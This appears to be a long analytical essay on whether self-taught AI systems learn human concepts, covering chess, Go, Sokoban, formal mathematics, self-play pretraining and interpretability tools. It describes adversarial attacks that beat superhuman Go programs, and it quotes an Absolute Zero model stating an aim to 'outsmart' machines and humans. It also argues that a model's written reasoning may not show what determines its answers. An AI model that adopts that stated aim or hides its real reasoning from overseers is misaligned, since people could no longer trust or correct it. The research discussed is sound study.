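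The third kind of probe did read the whole input, and its accuracy also fell with depth. However, it was the least accurate of the three on every concept, at 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary chess positions. It could have matched one of the better probes by ignoring everything except the move, so its low scores must partly reflect a failure to learn. This is probably because the labelled positions came from a set of only 1,500, while McGrath's probes had at least 50,000 each.

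Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 per cent, and infer that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the drops in their table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. A probe trained on one kind of position is likely to be less accurate when tested on another, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. For example, a probe for outposts may have learned to use signs that are common in ordinary chess but rare in Chess960.

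Human concepts sometimes remain easy to decode in a network's later layers. In Go, commentators' terms were easiest to decode from the later layers, both in the network trained by self-play and in the one trained by imitation. In Hex, patterns that could win the game immediately were clearest in the final layers, while patterns that mattered only later in the game were clearest in the middle layers. AlphaZero's scores for many concepts levelled off after the tenth layer but did not fall. Where a concept is easiest to decode seems to depend on when the network uses it.

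Weak decoding means that a particular probe failed to find a particular human concept. To show that the deep layers are alien, researchers would need to identify what those layers use instead and then find that people cannot learn it. Lomasov adapted one probe from Lisa Schut and colleagues' *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which looked for concepts in AlphaZero that go beyond human chess knowledge.

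## Does self-play also produce concepts people lack, and can they learn them?

McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero using probes that could detect only concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, March 2025), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and four co-authors searched for concepts that chess players lack and tested whether the world's best players could learn them.

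### Finding a concept nobody has named

Schut's team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. If the program chose a line because it made White's pieces more active, then whatever in the network represents active pieces should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one.

A concept in this method is a list of weights, v, like a probe's, and v · z scores how strongly the concept is present in a layer's activity, z. The researchers looked for the v that minimises

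|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while satisfying, at every step t,

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is its activity t moves into the rejected one. As with the probes, most of the weights end up at zero, which should strip out irrelevant detail. (The calculation also needs some minimum difference between the lines, because a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.) If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

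Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the team added rejected lines that branched off one or more moves later. They ignored pairs whose two lines the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

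To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network. They then calculated the rank of each layer's activity, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies. Two units that always rise and fall together add only one to the rank.

| Rank of the activity | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
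| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games produced about 5 per cent more directions than human games at layer 19, although their positions were no more varied. The team took this as a sign that these two layers might contain concepts absent from human play. The evidence is weak, because rank counts a direction however little it contributes, and a network trained on AlphaZero's games might simply represent that kind of position in finer detail.

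### Two filters

This procedure yields many vectors, including familiar concepts and quirks of a single position. The first filter keeps those that one network can teach another:

1. Find other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. These are the concept's prototypes.
2. Pick a student from the earlier versions of AlphaZero. The researchers used the latest version that agreed with the finished network's first choice in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
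3. Train the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the remaining ones, and compare it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The comparison in the last step matters because almost any lesson from a stronger player helps. In the published examples, students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken self-play between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. But training on the prototypes also made students better at random positions than training on random positions did, so part of what they learned was good chess in general.

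The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The paper links this figure to the choice of student rather than to students failing to learn. Some candidates may have been removed because no earlier version of AlphaZero disagreed with the finished one often enough to serve as a student.

The second filter selects for novelty. The researchers rebuilt each vector as closely as they could from the main directions of activity in human games, then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

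"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The filter measures whether positions from human games produce a certain pattern in AlphaZero's network, so it can't show whether players lack the idea. A grandmaster may know a plan well but rarely get to play it because opponents prevent it. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero causally uses the concept.

### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts that the others did not see. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

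*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gave the scores as percentages. The 2025 version gives them as puzzle counts, which makes clear how small the numbers are.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
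| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The two versions differ in the last row. The final one prints 7 of 15, which would be 47 per cent, but the 6-point improvement printed next to it fits only 7 of 16. That one-puzzle difference hardly matters compared with the fact that a single grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be consistent with those counts. Even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as the totals permit, the standard error would be at least about 0.32, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. As a cruder check, if each of the 10 concepts whose scores changed were equally likely to go up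 or down, 8 or more would go up about 5 per cent of the time. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

It is harder to establish why the grandmasters improved, because they had no control group. The student networks were compared with students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a strong player may just start looking for surprising moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but argue that world champions are less susceptible to it than weaker players because they search for hidden ideas all the time. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster missed all twelve puzzles before the lesson, so a hint about what sort of move to look for could evidently have helped even a champion.

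The third phase used different puzzles from the first so that the grandmasters couldn't recall the answers. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which rules out a consistent bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually hard puzzle can shift a concept's score by 25 points. Because every grandmaster had different concepts, comparing their results can't show which puzzles were unusually hard.

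A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues describe grandmasters who mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another, and the answer key is doubtful for at least two of the puzzles in the 2023 version. The same rule applied before and after the lesson, so its strictness can't explain the rise in scores, but it does affect how to interpret the rise. A player could score higher by getting a feel for which moves AlphaZero chooses without seeing why they are good, which might be enough for someone who only wants to predict the program.

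### One concept that a grandmaster picked up, and one that didn't take

The researchers describe one of their successes in detail. In a puzzle taken from the opening, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop off, and it retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

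That pawn decides the game a few moves later in AlphaZero's line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points of material for six by the usual count. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better after the trade but would be lost without the pawn.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, which guards a pawn and keeps a black knight out. Five moves later, AlphaZero pushes a pawn in front of White's king, sacrificing it. The grandmaster, who had missed this idea too, called the queen move useful and the pawn push "not natural".

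This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. That is encouraging but could easily be luck. The average success rate in the first phase was 25 per cent. A player with that same chance on every puzzle, before and after the lesson, would go from none to at least two about one time in twelve. Among 13 concepts, we would expect about one such case without any learning.

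It is also hard to say what the concept is, though it may be teachable. Players have names for all its parts, such as provoking a weakness, improving a piece and sacrificing material. The researchers describe the combination as using tactical threats for long-term ends, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also calculated how the vector relates to concepts that already have labels, and found links to space (how much of the board a side controls) and to recapturing, but these links don't define the concept.

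In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to teach a concept. The grandmaster found the pawn move g4 in one of its puzzles before the lesson, then missed the pawn move a4 in another afterwards. The two moves are on opposite sides of the board, and the grandmaster did not pick up whatever connected them for AlphaZero. Four puzzles are too few to show why. The concept may be beyond human reach, but the grandmaster may equally have found g4 for other reasons, faced a harder puzzle the second time, or thought too long about it, which the researchers list as a possible problem. The vector might even have combined two separate ideas.

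### What a teachability filter can't show

The human test can't show that people could learn all, or even most, of AlphaZero's concepts, because the grandmasters saw only those that had already proved teachable. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, this filter would tend to remove them.

The missing 97.6 per cent of candidate vectors also can't be counted as alien. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero with the same design, so a vector that even they could not learn from examples may have been noise. Others were probably ordinary concepts that every earlier version already had. The figure therefore does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

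The human test is still useful after the filter, because people may not be able to learn a concept that a network can. All 13 concepts had passed from one network to another, but the grandmasters failed to improve on 5 of them. Those 5 come closest in the study to being candidates for alien concepts, although a few more puzzles or a few more days might have changed the result. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could not try out their own moves against AlphaZero, which is how a player would normally find out why an idea fails.

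The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity and involve few of its units, so other kinds never reached the filter. It assumes that each plan expresses one concept, though a plan may depend on several. The pupils were also the best available, and what a world champion can learn in a few hours may be too hard for nearly everyone else, including most people who might have to inspect such a system.

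### What Go players learned from their programs

Go offers a much larger but less controlled test, because thousands of players have studied with superhuman programs for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. KataGo, a superhuman program that trains by self-play, estimated how much worse each move was than its own choice. The quality of the moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs came out in 2017.

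Players also began to play new moves earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence with no precedent in the records. This move should come later and later as records accumulate, but after the programs arrived it began to come earlier. The new moves also got better, going from 0.61 points below other moves on the study's quality index before the programs to 0.09 below afterwards.

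Professionals might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Several results count against that as the whole explanation:

- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well.
- So did moves from the 21st to the 50th, although by the 21st move 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.
- Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence would be of no use.

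Something evidently carried over to new positions, as it must if the concepts can be taught. The programs were very likely the cause. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs because of military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

It is less certain whether players acquired new concepts. A professional who learns that a supposedly bad move is good may need only old concepts to do so. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found little sign of a revolution in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The choice of the first two moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. No new family of openings appeared, whereas the 1930s had produced several.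 Beheim looked mainly at the first few moves and Shin's team at the first 60, so they can both be right. The programs may have changed how professionals continue an opening much more than how they begin one.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human Go games, in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human player more often as the games got more recent. The early part of this trend is good evidence that human play was converging with the program's, because those players had no program to copy. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, and from then on copying is the obvious explanation.

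Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous machine move in Go, but it is poor evidence about self-taught systems because AlphaGo, unlike AlphaZero, trained on human games. AlphaGo found the move despite that training, and estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

Chess did not show the jump seen in Go. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player" in style, but a change of style need not improve a player's moves. Chess professionals had been training with superhuman engines since about 2000, while Go players had none until 2016. Some of the jump in Go may therefore come from having a much stronger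 engine to learn from for the first time, rather than from the particular concepts it used.

### Rings that the programs misread

Superhuman Go programs also lack something that ordinary players have. In Go, players place stones on the crossings of a grid and capture a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Much of the skill is in judging which groups can still avoid capture.

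The programs misjudge groups that form a ring. An attacker builds a small group, lets the program surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about these attacks, the program misses many chances to save its stones and still rates its chance of winning as high many moves after the ring is lost. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes several such positions as "easy for a human to navigate correctly".

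Researchers found the weakness by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reports that this attacker won 94 games out of 100 with 8 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a later version won even when KataGo looked further ahead, with a search of 10 million steps per move. A member of that paper's team learned the attacker's strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

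The attack on KataGo also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and at least three other programs. All of them use networks that combine information from neighbouring points first. The researchers suspected that this design caused the weakness, so they trained a Go program with a different one, a vision transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it played at close to superhuman strength but was vulnerable to the same attack.

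One hypothesis is that these networks learn a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a ring. A count that moves from stone to stone would end in a branching group, but in a ring it could go around again and count the same liberties twice. Large rings are probably rare in self-play, so training would seldom correct the error.

If that is right, the network's concept of a safe group matches ours on nearly every position it met in training and differs on the rest, much as "grue" matches "green" on every emerald examined so far. People can still understand the concept, since they can state the fault in a sentence and learn to exploit it. On Chris Olah's chart, a system far beyond human ability should have concepts that go beyond ours. This case fits badly with that, because these programs play far better than any person but have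 a cruder concept of a safe group than an amateur does.

Retraining has only partly helped. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's developer David Wu has started about 0.1 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the attack is under way since December 2022. The retrained networks learned to beat the original attacker, but researchers then adjusted the attacker and it won again. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a new attacker that builds larger rings won 56 per cent of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that used more than 65,000 steps of search per move. It seems that a network can train on tens of thousands of examples of a concept and still learn something narrower.

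ELF OpenGo, one of the programs vulnerable to the trick, is also the self-play network in which probes found the vocabulary of human Go commentators. The probes were trained on ordinary games, where the network's evaluation of a group nearly always matches a person's, so the probes could not reveal the fault. An inspector using a probe to find it would have to include rings among the test positions, and would need some reason to think of them.

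## What do self-taught learners find outside board games?

People have studied chess and Go for centuries, so they already had words for much of what self-taught programs learned about them. Researchers have since looked at self-taught systems in settings where people supply less of the material: a puzzle without an opponent, formal mathematics, and arbitrary computer programs.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

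In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play by trial and error, with four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Unlike AlphaZero, the network has no search procedure and was not given a model of what its moves would do. It solves more puzzles when researchers make it stand still for a few moves first. This looks like planning, though a large stock of good habits might produce the same behaviour.

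Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. They let the network play thousands of puzzles and labelled each square by what the network went on to do there. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for each square. A probe that used only those numbers predicted both directions far better than one that used the raw board.

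When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. The network processes each position several times before it moves, and the routes grow with each pass, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first forms a short route, then replaces it with a longer one because the short one is blocked.

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short solution, which the network normally chose, and a longer one. They left the board unchanged but added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights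 of about the same size.

| Successful redirections | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Results with the random weights varied widely. Some sets worked quite well, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can stop the network from taking it. The box results are therefore not very convincing in the first layer, but they are convincing in the third.

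The routes therefore meet the standard for a readable concept. They also extend the evidence from Leela, which concerned single squares in a network that had learned to imitate a search, to routes in a network that had no search to imitate. However, the researchers chose both concepts in advance, and the network's design gives each square its own place in its activity, so a square-by-square plan is natural for it to learn.

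### Mathematics from axioms alone

Sokoban's designers set its goal, but part of the skill in mathematics is deciding what to try to prove. Poesia, Broman and colleagues built Minimo, an agent that chooses its own problems (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). It starts with the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory (the algebra of operations that can be undone). A single network, with random connections at first, both proposes statements and guides the search for their proofs. A random network would almost never write a well-formed statement, so at each step the program allows only symbols that could continue one.

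Training favours statements that the agent can prove, but only with difficulty. In the first rounds, it proves 10 to 20 per cent of what it proposes. The agent can also learn from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may find a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and the agent then trains on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this step, the agent ended up proposing only easy statements.

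After five rounds of 200 proposals each, Minimo had become better at proving theorems chosen by people, none of which it had trained on. These were 35 laws of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. Only the last version of Minimo could prove that "A if and only if B" implies "B if and only if A". The researchers had picked theorems that can be proved directly from the axioms, so the test suited the agent.

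The statements Minimo proposed for itself were much less like human mathematics. In group theory, e stands for the element that changes nothing. Early proposals included e = e. By the last round, the statement with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that for any element g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Anyone who has taken a first course in group theory can read this and see that it is true, but no mathematician would bother to state it, because both sides of the conclusion reduce to the identity element e.

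Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add definitions or reuse a theorem it has proved, so it mostly makes problems harder by making them longer. Mathematicians define a concept like a prime number once and can then state in a line what would otherwise take a paragraph. Because Minimo can't do this, we can't learn from its statements whether a self-taught mathematician would arrive at our definitions. Its network might contain useful distinctions of its own, but the tests measured only what it could state and prove.

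### Two networks and no data

Minimo still received axioms people had refined over many years. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system given almost no subject matter. Two networks start with random connections and learn together. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and every text, picture or sound file is a string of bytes. Neither network trains on anything people wrote, drew or recorded.

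The programs use a language with eight instructions. The instructions move along a row of cells, add or subtract 1, mark the start and end of a loop, read a random byte, and print the current byte. In principle, they are enough to compute anything a computer can. Every string of instructions runs without error, so even an untrained generator produces some output.

The hard part is choosing what to reward. If the generator earned a reward whenever the learner predicted badly, it could win forever by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the learner has been learning:

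1. Compare the learner's connections now with its connections halfway through the training so far. The difference is the direction in which learning has moved them.
2. For each program, calculate how the connections would have to change to predict its output better.
3. Give the generator a larger reward the more strongly this change lies along the direction from step 1.

Output that the learner already predicts well requires almost no change, and random output requires changes in no consistent direction, so both should earn little reward. But the formula ignores sign, so a program that would reverse the learner's earlier changes also earns a reward, which this reasoning doesn't justify. The researchers chose the formula after trying several at small scale. When they included the sign, the learner predicted text slightly better and most other data slightly worse.

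They also tested whether the reward mattered, using networks with about a million adjustable connections. The scores below are in bits per byte, and lower is better. A learner that gives all 256 byte values the same probability scores 8.

| Generator's training | Web text | Small photographs | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as described | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
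| No generator, programs drawn at random | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |
| Reward reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 11.00 |

The learner learned very little from random programs, even though it could in principle have met any pattern among them. The generator helped by selecting programs to suit the learner's progress.

### Fibonacci by round 512

Cowsik and colleagues searched the generator's programs for five families of number sequence, including the Fibonacci type, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Geometric sequences had appeared by round 256, and Fibonacci-type, quadratic and cubic ones by round 512. The researchers saved programs only every 256 rounds, so the sequences may have appeared earlier.

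For comparison, they drew 164 million programs at random. These contained 1,526 arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, and none from the other four families. From this they calculated that a random search would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find a sequence from any of those four families.

The self-play dates are the earliest from a set of experiments, so they make self-play look somewhat faster than it typically is. An arithmetic sequence appeared in round 0, before the generator had learned anything, although random search should take about 105 rounds to find one. That was probably luck in one of many runs, but such luck is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in four families.

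People also contributed more to these discoveries than "zero data" suggests. Besides the eight basic instructions, they gave the generator ten shortcuts for patterns common in programs people write. One shortcut triples a number and puts the result in the next cell. The geometric sequence 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 comes from a program that does little more than repeat this shortcut. The random search had the same shortcuts, so the comparison is fair.

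People chose the five families too, so a sequence that was just as regular but belonged to none of them would not have counted. One of the cubic sequences begins 0, 254, 236, 74, because the numbers wrap around at 256, and few of us would recognise it without working it out. The search therefore shows that self-play quickly finds some human mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of what self-play finds is human mathematics.

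### Predicting a world the learner has never seen

The more surprising result is that the learner got better at predicting real data, including text, photographs, speech, melodies and computer code. As computing power C increased, the error followed the curve

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computing would not remove. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computing removed about 25 per cent of the error above the floor. For melodies, α was 0.249, and the same increase removed about 44 per cent. Published values for networks that trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. But α measures only how fast the error falls towards the floor, and a learner that has never seen any text should have a much higher floor.

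It is hard to say how much of this improvement involves anything we would call a concept. In the DNA test, for example, the file contains the letters A, C, G and T, each as a capital or a small letter, so there are eight symbols. A learner could score 3 bits just by treating all eight as equally likely. The small learner trained on random programs scored 3.02, and the one trained by self-play scored 2.29. Capitals and small letters come in long runs, so a learner that also predicted that the case would stay the same would usually have only four symbols to choose from, and could score about 2 bits. The self-play learner could have reached its score this way, without any concept of a gene.

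There is better evidence that it learned to add. Without training the learner further, Cowsik and colleagues showed it pairs of bytes, each followed by their sum, and then a new pair without a sum. With no examples it guessed common bytes, and after a few it copied earlier bytes. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight examples the first four as well. People adding in columns also get the right-hand digits first. Learners trained on random programs or on sentences from artificial grammars did poorly on such tasks, although the grammars were the better preparation for predicting text and code.

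The networks in this study were tiny compared with a commercial language model, with fewer than 25 million connections. Real data also influenced the learner indirectly, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by how well it predicted web text and DNA. Nobody has shown that the recognisable sequences help the learner predict real data. Researchers could test this by removing every Fibonacci-type program from the training and checking whether prediction gets worse. Cowsik and colleagues leave tests of this kind to future work.

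### Structure that many worlds share

Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by dividing what a network learns into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that help to predict data from many different sources, such as copying, recursion and parts built from smaller parts. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as the name of the French capital. They write the error as

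error = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the network, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. (C is now just a constant.) Self-play without data can increase only D_u. The contingent term never shrinks, so it becomes part of the floor.

The formula fits the results, but this is weak support because the researchers assume that self-play produces universal structure at the rate needed to give the observed curve. In a more persuasive experiment, they trained a learner already trained by self-play on photographs until it stopped improving. It needed 421 million bytes on average, compared with 588 million for a network that started from random connections. By the end, the difference in their error was much smaller. We would expect this if self-play had taught the learner general patterns but none of the facts.

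If the split is right, people should be able to read a self-taught system's concepts of repetition, order, counting and nesting. These are useful for predicting almost anything, so any capable learner should have some version of them, and people already have names for them. The concept of a dog should appear only in a learner whose world contains dogs. AlphaZero's chess concepts would also be world-specific, and it could form them because it had the rules. The theory of natural latents leads to a similar conclusion, since it guarantees matching concepts only to learners that make the same predictions about the same things. A system that learns in simulated worlds should therefore share our concepts of number whatever the simulation contains, but our concepts of people only if the simulation contains something like people.

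However, universal structure may be unfamiliar. It could include any pattern that a program can produce, and most such patterns have no name. Which patterns a learner finds simple also depends on its starting instructions. On this machine 255 + 1 = 0, so a sequence that seems to us to break off and restart may follow a single rule for the learner. We can learn that rule easily because hours on a clock wrap around the same way, but other patterns may be harder. To test the prediction, researchers would have to look inside the learner for concepts such as counting, then alter them to see whether its predictions change.

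### "Zero" systems that start with human text

Two better-known systems have "zero" in their names, but both began as language models that had trained on human text.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), "zero data" means that nobody gave the system any tasks. A language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing, and a computer checks the answer by running the program. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of its attempts that succeed, but the reward is zero if r is 0 or 1. After this training, which used only programming puzzles, one version's average score on mathematics tests was 15.2 percentage points higher.

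The starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, had already learned from enormous amounts of text and code. Larger starting models gained more. One with 3 billion connections improved by 5.7 points overall, one with 7 billion by 10.2, and one with 14 billion by 13.2. This would make sense if self-play mainly draws out abilities the model already has, but larger networks may simply learn more from the same practice.

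The system's reasoning stayed in readable English, and it wrote plans as comments inside its programs, such as "Step 1: Filter out even numbers". The Llama version once wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". That statement is alarming, but it is poor evidence of what self-play alone would produce, because people have written many stories about machines with this ambition.

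DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. The "zero" means that DeepSeek, the company that built it, skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

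R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. DeepSeek suggests that this happened because the base model had trained mostly on those two languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports a related effect in other models, whose reasoning returned to the main language of their training text as reinforcement learning went on. In both cases the models used existing human languages. Someone who knew both English and Chinese could read R1-Zero's mixture, so switching languages is not a sign of alien concepts.

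DeepSeek used human help to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, easier to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators corrected some of R1-Zero's reasoning for R1 to learn from. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and discarded solutions that mixed languages. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, which suggests that the most effective reasoning already differed slightly from the most readable, even in a model that began with human text.

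Readable reasoning may also reveal little about how a model reaches its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the written steps affect the answer or that a reader can use them to check it. A model could therefore write its reasoning in fluent English while the concepts that determine its answer are present only in its internal activity.

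## How should researchers read a system when no human label may fit?

Most of the evidence that self-taught systems have human concepts comes from probes, and researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of and labelled. This can make a system look more human than it is. Suppose a network uses 1,000 concepts, and people have 100 of them. Researchers probe for 120 human concepts and find those 100, a success rate of 83 per cent. If the network used another 99,000 concepts that people lack, the success rate would still be 83 per cent, even though the share of the network's concepts that people have would fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

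A probe can also score well when the network's concept only partly matches the human one. For example, the Go programs' concept of a safe group matches ours except when the group forms a ring. To find concepts they haven't thought of, researchers need a method that starts from the network rather than from a human label.

### Splitting activity into features

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that take a concept as input, such as probing, from methods that produce concepts as output. The best-known of the second kind is the sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a network usually helps represent many concepts, so listing what each unit responds to is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of features, each a fixed pattern of activity with a variable strength. There can be far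 more features than units, but only a few features are active at once.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine coloured shapes and puts them one at a time into four buckets. The right bucket depends on which of two rules is in force, and the rules assign each shape to different buckets. The agent isn't told which rule applies, so it has to try a move and see whether the game accepts it. It first learned to make legal moves from program-generated examples, then learned the rest from reward.

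At each decision point, the agent's network produces 256 numbers, h. The autoencoder handles them in two steps:

1. An encoder turns h into z, a list of feature strengths. No strength can be negative, and most are zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild h.

Training minimises

(rebuilt h − h)² + β × (sum of the strengths in z) + 0.1 × (error in predicting the agent's action scores from z)

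The middle term determines how the autoencoder splits activity into features, because it penalizes their total strength. Suppose two units both have an activity of 3. The autoencoder could rebuild this with one feature for each unit, each at a strength of 3, for a total of 6. Or it could use a single feature whose pattern involves both units equally. If every pattern has length 1, that takes a strength of 3√2, or about 4.2. Both versions are accurate, but the single feature has the smaller penalty, so two units that often rise together will tend to share a feature.

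Some of the resulting features were easy to describe. One was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of a game, a move that succeeded about half the time. It seems to mark the agent's habit of trying one rule before it knows which applies. Tan and colleagues also grouped all the features that were at least 80 per cent precise for a given shape. At least one feature in the group was active in 78.5 per cent of the decisions that involved that shape. For buckets the figure was 100 per cent, but the features in a bucket's group were wrong on different decisions, so when any of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 per cent of the time.

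These scores cover only shapes, buckets and actions that the researchers had listed, so, like probes, they can't detect a concept that nobody listed. The last term in the formula also favours features that predict actions, which makes it less surprising that features for buckets turned up. The researchers didn't alter any features to see whether the agent used them.

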